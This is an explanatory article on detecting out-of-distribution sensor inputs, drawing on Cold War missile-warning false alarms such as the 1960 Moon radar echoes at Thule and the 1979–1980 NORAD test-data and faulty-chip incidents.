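# Catching out-of-distribution sensor inputs before automated systems act on them

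## What is an out-of-distribution sensor input, and when does it become dangerous?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a sensor reading from conditions that an automated system's training data, or its designers' assumptions and tests, did not cover. The term comes from machine learning, where the "distribution" is the statistical spread of the examples a model learned from. The problem is older than the term and also affects systems that don't learn. Missile warning systems have had it since at least 1960. They can display a reading nobody planned for as a nuclear attack, and operators then have minutes to choose a response that they may be unable to take back.

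Any such system has a sensor, a decision rule and an action. Take a barrier at a truck depot, with a camera, a classifier trained on pictures of trucks and cars, and a motor that lifts the barrier for trucks. Suppose a dog wanders up and the camera takes a sharp picture of it. The classifier has only two labels, and their probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot output "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a model may confidently label the dog a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some of the dog's features. The barrier then goes up even though no part has broken, because the builders didn't plan for this input.

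Letting a dog into a depot does little harm, and a guard can lower the barrier again. The same mistake is dangerous when the action is hard to reverse, or when it triggers further actions before anyone has looked at the picture.

### Outside of what?

The obvious boundary for a trained model is its training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines out-of-distribution inputs as all possible inputs except the in-distribution ones, which leaves open where the boundary lies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw two boundaries. One encloses the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the developers specify the system and argue that it is safe. The other encloses the part of that domain that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European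 cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. There can also be gaps within the learned region, where training failed to teach the model a particular sign despite adequate images.

A rule-based system has no training set, so its "distribution" is whatever its designers assumed and tested. A Celsius reading sent to a program that expects Fahrenheit is out of distribution in this sense. Designers cannot list every such case in advance. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, states that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

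The American warning satellites of that period fell between the two types. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compared each infrared signature with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. The signatures from those earlier launches served as its distribution.

An input can be rare without being OOD. The hottest day in ten years of weather records is an anomaly, but it belongs to the same distribution as the other days, while a reading from a thermometer that somebody has moved indoors comes from a different one. Li and colleagues make this distinction because an outlier can come from a sparse part of the familiar distribution even when nothing has shifted.

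### Four kinds of novelty

The machine-learning literature mostly deals with two kinds of out-of-distribution input. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the system receives an input for which it has no label. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) covers both. For a system that guards a dangerous action, two more kinds deserve separate treatment: a fault in the sensor or the link that carries its data, and realistic data from the wrong source. Hart and Goldwater list four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when American commanders held a high-level conference about a possible attack, and these provide an example of each kind, though not always a clear one.

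Covariate shift means that familiar objects appear under new conditions, as when a vision model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. Odom (1980) wrote in a White House memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that launches from there were "not unusual". But one missile's "threat fan", the range of places where its path might end, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

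Semantic shift occurs when an input falls outside the categories a system was built to distinguish, like the dog at the depot. The closest match in the senators' list dates from October 1979, when a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The object was neither a missile nor empty sky, and the radar generated a report of a launch and an impact.

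A faulty sensor or link can produce a strange input even when nothing strange has happened outside. In June 1980, a bad chip in a communications computer put false missile counts into messages to American command posts. Hodge and colleagues treat hardware and software faults as one cause of covariate shift, alongside fog and unfamiliar roads. That grouping works as a description of the data, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because a longer look at the sky is the right response to an odd object there but not to a bad chip.

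Realistic data from the wrong source is hard to recognize as out-of-distribution. In November 1979, simulated data got into the computer system of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, and produced indications of a mass raid. A good simulation resembles what the system is built to detect, so its content looks familiar. The problem is its provenance, meaning where it came from and whether it is live.

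Some researchers use "OOD" more narrowly. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, reserves the term for semantic shift and counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a classifier ought to recognise a known object in bad light. That is a reasonable expectation, but a safety monitor has to account for classifiers that don't meet it, so the broader meaning is more useful for warning systems.

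### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning of an attack or hazard that does not exist. A miss is a real attack or hazard that the system fails to report or somebody dismisses.

False alarms and missed detections trade off because most detectors reduce a messy signal to a number and compare it with a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infrared detector scores brightness from 0 to 100. Fires and other natural sources score up to 60, and missile launches score above 40. A threshold of 40 catches every launch but also flags the brighter fires. Raising it to 60 excludes the fires but misses the dimmer launches. In general, if s is the score and t the threshold, the false-alarm rate is P(s > t | no launch) and the miss rate is P(s ≤ t | launch). Raising t can never increase the false-alarm rate or reduce the miss rate. The same trade-off applies to an out-of-distribution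 (OOD) score, a number meant to rise as an input looks less familiar.

Both rates can fall together only if extra information separates the two ranges, such as data from a better sensor or a second one of a different type. Otherwise, someone has to choose which rate to lower at the expense of the other. Hart and Goldwater say the American system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch without swamping its operators with irrelevant detections, and call this balance "a continuing problem". The designers leaned towards sensitivity, which led to 78 conferences in 1979 alone about detections that might have threatened North America.

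Too many false alarms can also lead people to miss real ones. In the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater also worried that the officers on duty might not have been able to handle a real attack if stray data had come first.

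Nobody had ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so a real one would also have been out of distribution. It is therefore not safe to assume that an input is an error because it looks unlike anything seen before.

### The American early-warning chain in 1980

Hart and Goldwater divide the chain into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The Pave Paws radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after their launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one fired from a submarine can take much less.

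The data went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four directly. Every other sensor fed only NORAD, which analysed the data, so the other three posts received only what NORAD's computers sent them of that data.

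Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors using different physical effects should both confirm an attack. It helps because the two sensors make different mistakes. A forest fire is hot but leaves no missile track on a radar, and a dead satellite returns a radar echo but burns no fuel. However, the rule delays confirmation, because the radars see the missile minutes after the satellites do. It also had an exception. Lt. Col. Richard Cammarota, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the mid-1980s, says no significant action normally followed until a second source had verified the sighting, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". And the rule protects only against sensor errors. An error that enters the computers after the two data streams merge can imitate both sensors at once.

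When a threat or even ambiguous data appeared, officers at the four posts held up to three conferences. The first, a missile display conference, brought the duty officers together to evaluate the data and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat to North America existed. If a threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to help the forces survive. The third, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980. GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, while Brown's memo mentions only a missile display conference that day.

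The division of labour between machines and people looked roughly like this:

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting heat or a radar echo and sending on the data | Machines |
| Comparing signatures, predicting impact points, filling the displays | Machines |
| Calling a missile display conference | Duty officers |
| Judging whether North America was under threat | NORAD's commander |
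| Sending bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines | SAC's duty officer, under a standing instruction |
| Launching the Pacific Command's airborne command post | Pacific Command, because a threat assessment conference had begun |
| Ordering a nuclear attack | Senior civilian and military leaders |

Hart and Goldwater report that until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. Brown's memo adds that SAC did so as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A person gave the order, but the instructions left that person nothing to judge, so the step was automatic in practice. This fits poorly with Hart and Goldwater's insistence that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that "only these personnel can direct any action".

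The Pacific Command's aircraft is a stranger case, since its trigger was a meeting about the evidence rather than the evidence.

The argument for these arrangements is that crews can switch engines off and aircraft can land. In another memo to Carter, later quoted in Time magazine, Brown wrote that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

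Both could be right about the American side, but whether a step is reversible depends partly on who else is watching. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, recounts that journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not promise that this wouldn't happen.

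The checks between a warning and an attack could also weaken. The Archive cites the nuclear-command analyst Bruce Blair, who argues that safeguards such as confirming an attack weakened after American planners adopted an option in the late 1970s to launch while under attack. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with the semi-automatic system Perimeter. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

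### Four false warnings

In October 1960, a missile warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. On 9 November 1979, a simulated raid in NORAD's computers appeared at the same time on screens at SAC headquarters and in the Pentagon. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the launch of several American missiles, according to Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar technicians like that of an American Trident missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

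## How did the Moon set off a missile warning in 1960?

The first four radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) stood near Thule, on the west coast of Greenland. Each had a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide and sent out two flat fans of pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. From the missile's positions in the two fans, a computer could calculate its path and predict its point of impact to within about 300 miles, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official US Air Defense Command history.

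Under the Air Force's 1957 requirement, the system had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of that requirement doesn't mention the Moon. Thule began limited service on 1 October 1960 without a tracking radar. Such a radar could have locked on to a single object and was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Money was short, and builders only started work on one that month.

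The fullest account of what happened next at the site is in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000), a history of radar work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design BMEWS. Thule's warning reports started at the lowest threat level and rose rapidly to the highest. The site automatically sent NORAD a series of messages about an impending missile attack. But before anyone could alert the president or SAC's bombers, command-centre staff had to confirm the warning with the radar site by telephone.

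An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time to check the radar because he believed it was malfunctioning. He turned off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and the echoes stopped. He concluded that they were reflections from the Moon.

The telephone rule gave him time to do this. But by 1980, SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack.

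### How something so distant looked close

A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to travel out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after t seconds comes from a range of R = ct/2. Stone and Banner give the system's required range as 4,800 km, and an echo from there takes 0.03 seconds. The Moon is 384,400 km away on average, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds.

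The radar could detect the Moon despite its distance because the Moon is a huge target, with a disc of roughly 9.5 trillion square metres. Lincoln Laboratory's prototype at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts had to detect a target of one square metre at 4,800 km. The Moon is about 80 times farther away than that. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the same object at the Moon's range would return about 41 million times less power. On a rough calculation, the Moon's echo would still be over 2,000 times stronger than the one-square-metre target's, even if only one percent of the disc's area counted.

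The laboratory also used Millstone for pioneering radar experiments on the Moon and planets, so its engineers were well placed to know about lunar echoes. But *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the false alarm to a problem that no one had considered during the design.

The echo looked close because the radar kept transmitting while it was on its way. If a radar sends f pulses per second and matches every echo to the latest pulse, it can only measure ranges correctly up to

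R_u = c / 2f

which engineers call the unambiguous range. An echo from further away arrives after one or more later pulses have gone out, and the radar reports

R_apparent = R − nR_u

where n is the number of those later pulses.

ArmsNet, an unofficial compilation of data on military equipment, lists a rate of 27 pulses per second for the AN/FPS-50, the type of search radar at Thule. That may be the rate of a version from 1971, but it would have suited the original too, since it gives an unambiguous range of about 5,552 km, slightly more than the required 4,800. At that rate the radar would send 69 more pulses before the Moon's echo came back:

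384,400 − 69 × 5,551.7 ≈ 1,330 km

The Moon would then appear 1,330 km away, well within the range at which the system looked for missiles. This figure only illustrates the mechanism, and the range displayed that day may have been different. The Moon's distance changes by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month, and a rate of 27.1 pulses per second would move the apparent range to about 2,750 km. The pulse timing produces a remainder without any programming mistake, although some retellings blame a computer program that dropped digits and displayed only the remainder.

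The Moon could also have appeared on the radar as several objects. Echoes from its edge arrive up to 11.6 milliseconds after those from its nearest point. That delay is nearly six times the pulse length that ArmsNet lists, so the radar could have registered the Moon at several ranges, and then again on the next sweep.

### What the transmitter test could show

Turning off the transmitter tested the sensor, and a machine could in principle run the same test. If the echoes had continued, they couldn't have been reflections of the radar's own pulses, and the likely cause would have been electrical interference or a fault in the receiver. They stopped, which suggests that something outside was reflecting the pulses. This counts against the captain's first guess, a malfunction, but it doesn't rule out an attack, because echoes from missiles would have stopped too.

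The delay between switching off the transmitter and losing the echoes would have shown whether they came from missiles or the Moon. This follows from the physics, and Stone and Banner don't report that anyone measured the delay. Echoes continue for 2R/c seconds after the transmitter goes off, where R is the range and c is the speed of light. Echoes from missiles at 4,800 km would stop after 0.03 seconds, which looks instantaneous, while echoes from the Moon would last another 2.6 seconds. Because no later pulses are sent, the delay gives the true range. A half-second timing error would put the range off by 75,000 km, but the object would still be far too distant to be a missile.

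Ray says that the beams swept back and forth within a few seconds, so the display may have refreshed too slowly to show the delay clearly. The captain might have had to repeat the test several times.

If he didn't notice a delay, he needed some other reason to think of the Moon, such as knowing that it had just risen in that direction, but Stone and Banner don't give one. The test is the most informative check anyone is supposed to have made during the incident, yet the only account that mentions it is theirs, written forty years later. Their account does come from the laboratory that sent a team to Thule to investigate in December 1960.

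### Conflicting accounts

Other writers give a different date and credit other people. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, covers the alarm briefly. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* (1962) profiles Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the BMEWS project for its main contractor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), before joining NASA. Time's *Actuals* describes a CBS television programme that re-created the event.

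| Account | Date | What exposed the false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray | 5 October | The computer predicted no impacts |
| Wainstein and colleagues | 5 October | No predicted impact points; a later investigation identified the Moon |
| Stone and Banner | 6 September | The captain's transmitter test |
| Time, profile of Holmes | A night in October | Holmes recognised the Moon from a description by telephone |
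| Time, on the CBS programme | 5 October | No point of origin and no impact points |

The September date is probably a mistake. Stone and Banner themselves place the alarm in the site's initial operating phase, in the fall, and according to both official histories, that phase began at the end of September or the start of October. The Moon's phase doesn't help in choosing between the dates because they are 29 days apart, almost exactly one lunar month.

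It is harder to say who recognised the Moon. In Time's version, somebody woke Holmes at his home in Moorestown, and he worked out the answer from a description of the signals. Both this and the captain's story could be true, since the captain could have established that the echoes were real reflections and Holmes could have explained them. Each story may also give one man too much credit, and Wainstein and colleagues don't name the person who recognised the Moon.

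NORAD could reject the warning without knowing its cause. The best-supported cue in the case is the absence of impact predictions. Ray reports that NORAD staff treated the alarm as false when none appeared, and Wainstein and colleagues report that both NORAD and SAC did. An attack has to land somewhere, so a warning at the highest level with no predicted impacts contradicted itself.

Neither history explains why the computer could raise the top alarm without predicting an impact. The target's speed may be part of the reason. The radar had a bank of filters that measured speed towards or away from it. The Moon's distance from Thule changes by well under a kilometre per second, while a missile's can change by several, so the computer may have been unable to fit a missile's path to such a slow object.

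The Moon's slow climb could also have suggested that the echoes weren't from missiles. Ray reports that it entered the lower fan first and the upper fan 20 minutes later. A missile 3,000 km away and climbing at 3 km per second would cross the gap in about a minute. The system promised as little as 15 minutes' warning, so the first warheads could also have arrived within those 20 minutes. But Ray doesn't say that anyone reasoned this way, and Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one fan. The 20 minutes also looks too short. At Thule's latitude the Moon can't climb much faster than 3.5 degrees an hour, so it should have taken about an hour to move from the centre of one fan to the centre of the other.

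Popular versions add that the warning showed too many missiles to be believable. The number ranges from dozens in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* to more than a hundred in Time's article on the CBS programme and up to a thousand in some retellings. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles at the time, but that comparison is easier to make in hindsight. Ray notes that when the Air Force was planning BMEWS, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 such missiles by 1960. A hundred objects on the screen would have matched that forecast.

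The best-known cue is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. In retellings based on Annie Jacobsen's *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where Khrushchev was and judged that Moscow was unlikely to attack while its leader was in the target country. He also asked whether there was any intelligence of a coming attack, and there was none. The story fits the October date, since Khrushchev only reached New York on 19 September. The reasoning is good, but neither official history nor either Time article mentions it, so the evidence that it influenced the decision is much weaker than the evidence for the missing impact predictions.

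Wright points out that accounts of the mood also differ, from a calm check of the system to a "sense of panic". Time's profile of Holmes describes a "frantic flap" and bombers poised on runways. Some of that may have been routine, because SAC kept half its force on 15-minute ground alert in the early 1960s. A passage from a 1973 book by Marc Ian Barasch, reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland*, goes further, describing aircraft scrambling and crews fuelling missiles. But the passage is poor evidence that missiles were fuelled, because it makes basic mistakes. It calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which was the name of a communications network in Alaska, and puts the Moon 250,000 nautical miles away, further than it ever gets.

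### Where "99.9 percent" comes from

Many retellings say that the system was 99.9 percent certain of an attack. Wright gives this figure without a source in his article of 5 October 2015. It also appears in retellings of Jacobsen's book, which came out three weeks earlier. It isn't in Ray, Wainstein and colleagues, or the two Time articles, so it can be traced back only to 2015, 55 years after the event.

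Ray records that the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time. The 99.9 percent figure may have started as someone's paraphrase of that level, in which case no computer calculated it. Even if a computer did calculate it, the figure could have meant only that the echoes weren't random noise. Wright says the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon.

### Two repairs

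RCA proposed what Stone and Banner call a low-perigee test. The perigee is the point of an orbit closest to the Earth's center. A satellite's perigee is above the ground, but a missile's is below it, because the missile hits the surface before reaching that point. Stone and Banner don't describe the procedure, but the name suggests that the computer calculated an orbit from the echoes and used its perigee to judge whether the object could be a missile. The test removed most, but not all, of the false alarms from the Moon. Some may have remained because the calculation started from the false range, and some false ranges would happen to produce a believable missile path.

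A member of the Lincoln Laboratory team that visited in December found a simpler solution: changing the radar's operating frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo returns within 0.03 seconds, almost always before the next change. The Moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the receiver has moved to another frequency and misses it. At 27 pulses per second, the radar would miss at most one echo from a real missile each time it changed frequency.

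Alternating between two frequencies wouldn't quite work. A pulse sent 1.6 seconds into one two-second period would return at about 4.2 seconds, when the radar had just switched back to the original frequency. Rotating through three frequencies avoids this. Stone and Banner don't say how many the radar used, but they say the method could remove the Moon's echoes unconditionally. RCA's test depended on how much an echo resembled a missile, whereas changing the frequency in effect marked each pulse with the time it left, so the resemblance no longer mattered.

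The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, and engineers built it into the radar along with other improvements. Wright says scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks, but if the alarm was on 5 October, this one took more than three months. Wainstein and colleagues mention only "improved gating procedures", meaning ways of filtering out unwanted signals.

After the Moon stopped causing false alarms, other sources did. Ray describes spurious reports from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators used for maintenance. These reports appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff didn't overreact to them. Site managers had suppressors fitted to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments began to trigger both fans, at Thule and at the second site in Alaska, until engineers installed another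 modification in July 1961.

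## How did test data and a faulty chip imitate a Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980?

The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers that NORAD used to process and pass on satellite and radar data. The satellites and radars themselves had detected nothing, unlike the radar at Thule in 1960, which really had detected something.

Duty officers had little practice with this kind of error. They held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater report that all of them followed either a real detection or a change to the sensors. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

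### 9 November 1979

Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the official explanation in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. A test attack scenario had got into the live warning display at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

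In less than a minute, officers at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. The conference participants judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

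Brown noted that the satellites, their data links and the radars were all working normally. Otherwise, the fact that they detected nothing would have been weak evidence against an attack. To use invented figures, if a satellite has a 50% chance of spotting each missile and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 200 is 0.5²⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁶⁰. But a dead data link would hide all 200 at once. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the link has failed without anyone noticing, the chance of detecting nothing during a real attack is also about one in 1,000. Detecting nothing is still strong evidence against an attack, but the number of missiles on the screen adds almost nothing to that evidence.

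Meanwhile, NORAD alerted its interceptor force and ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded in November 1979. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. But Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were on heightened alert, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, describes both forces as on "full alert". Brown's version deserves more weight because he wrote it in a secret memo within two weeks of the event. However, it doesn't explain why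 SAC didn't alert its bombers, as its standing instruction in June 1980 required on any sign of attack. Either SAC introduced that instruction after November 1979, somebody at SAC chose not to follow it, or Brown's account is incomplete.

According to the headline of the National Security Archive's 2020 update, screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This count and Brown's could both be right, because Brown's covers only submarine missiles. The timings are harder to reconcile, since by Brown's account the conference dismissed the threat in under six minutes. NORAD's briefers supported his account that December, though both he and they were defending the system. They told Senator Hart that officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

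Brown's memo didn't satisfy everyone who read it, according to source notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the period. Carter wrote on his copy that this was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called the memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened.

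### Was it a training tape?

The usual account is that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer. Newspapers reported this at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, and Wright repeats it.

The official accounts from Brown and GAO don't mention training or a technician with a tape. Brown refers to the "inadvertent introduction" of a test scenario, and GAO says that "test scenario data" reached the online computers. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. According to the Archive, NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display.

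A test tape may still have been involved. In a cable of 28 November 1979, the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake, but not through operator error. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was less sure. In March 1980 he wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated".

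So it is well established that the data came from a test, but not how they entered the live system. The tape story attributes this to one person's mistake and draws attention away from an earlier decision. NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on its operational computers and asked for a separate machine, but the request failed for lack of funds.

### Test data again, in March 1980

Brown assured Carter that a repeat was no longer possible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

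On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at a Pave Paws radar on the West Coast that had not yet entered service. Its computer misclassified a simulated target as real and passed it to NORAD. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite warning network, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and the test data went out as real. In a memo, William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, blamed the order that the station received rather than the operator who followed it.

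No forces reacted on either day. The organisers had told all users about the 6 March test 72 hours in advance. Lights in NORAD's command centre showed that a test was in progress, and everyone involved was on an open telephone line. They recognised the mistake immediately because they knew where the data came from, so they didn't need to find a flaw in the apparent attack.

This worked, but the record of where the data came from was in people's memories and on a panel of lights, while the data themselves were mislabeled. This approach could also lead people who expect simulated missiles to dismiss a real launch during the test.

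### Random 2s

The 1980 alarms came from a different fault. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody acted, but NORAD began to investigate.

The next episode, in the early hours of 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The chronology below combines Hart and Goldwater's account, Brown's 7 June Department of Defense memo to Carter, and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

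| Minutes after the first display | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; its screen then shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed |
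| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The president's emergency aircraft also taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and an officer there told the crew to hold, according to a Defense Department fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), circulated on 5 June.

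The false numbers came from filler messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts so that they could check that their lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer put them together after NORAD's main computers had analysed the sensor data. A fault in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s, in random positions and in messages to random command posts.

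In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn one into the other. Engineers from Ford Aerospace traced the fault to a 74175, a common chip that stores four bits.

The chip is the best explanation anyone has offered, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Random 2s can't account for the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 missiles displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June, since 9 and 6 each differ from 0 by two bits and 2 differs by only one. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) records that a task force of outside experts reviewed the computers on 11 and 12 June. According to the National Security Archive, the task force thought the chip was the most likely cause but wasn't certain. Three laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again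 under test.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

- The sensors themselves showed no missiles.
- The numbers didn't follow any logical sequence for an attack. The 220 missiles that had "already impacted" are the plainest example, since nobody had watched them arrive.
- The command posts were seeing different attacks. When SAC's screen first showed 200 missiles, no other post's screen showed any.

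NORAD's own warning screen never showed the false data because it received its information by another route. When SAC's staff telephoned shortly after the first display, NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. NORAD also seems to have switched off its output to the other posts at about the time the false numbers stopped. Like the captain's transmitter test at Thule, switching off the output could show which path the signal was taking but not whether it was true.

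It's hard to see why the alarm then went on for so long. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference prompted the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft, which stayed up for several hours.

### Why the first fix didn't stop the repeat

After 3 June, NORAD's programmers installed what Budura calls a "software trap", which was supposed to recognise the error if it came back and interrupt the false message. NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

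The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap didn't catch it in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's screen showed 6 and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again.

Brown told Carter that the fix had failed to identify the error immediately, but he didn't give a reason. Two explanations seem plausible. The programmers may have put the fix in the wrong place. The multiplexer came after the main computers, so a program that checked the data before it reached the multiplexer would have found the correct zeros. Or they may have made the fix too specific. The first alarm began with two submarine-launched missiles and the second with 2,000 intercontinental ones, so a program written to detect the first pattern could have missed the second. Either way, they were writing a fix for a fault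 they hadn't yet found, and the fact sheet of 4 June describes the cause as "as yet undetermined".

The same fact sheet said that all testing and corrective work was moving to a separate computer system. But two days later, NORAD was looking for the fault on computers that could still send false attack warnings to SAC.

The officers handled the second alarm faster. After 3 June, the command posts had opened a permanent telephone link known as Voice Tell. On 6 June, NORAD formally reported no attack three and a half minutes after the first display, compared with nearly half an hour on 3 June. The conference ended about thirty seconds later. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, a few minutes longer than the false numbers did.

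GAO probably erred in listing a threat assessment conference that day, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the incident stayed below that level.

### Which checks worked both times

The 1979 data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack. The numbers were consistent with each other, and the same information appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The 1980 data had little of this consistency, either among the numbers or across the three sites.

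| Check | November 1979 | June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the sensors show the missiles directly? | No | No |
| Does the attack develop in a believable way? | Apparently yes | No |
| Do the command posts' warning displays agree? | Yes | No |
| Does NORAD's own screen show an attack? | Yes | No |

Only the first check exposed both false alarms, and it was the only one that compared the display with something outside NORAD's computers. A program that looked for impossible sequences or disagreements between displays would probably have caught the random 2s but accepted the test scenario.

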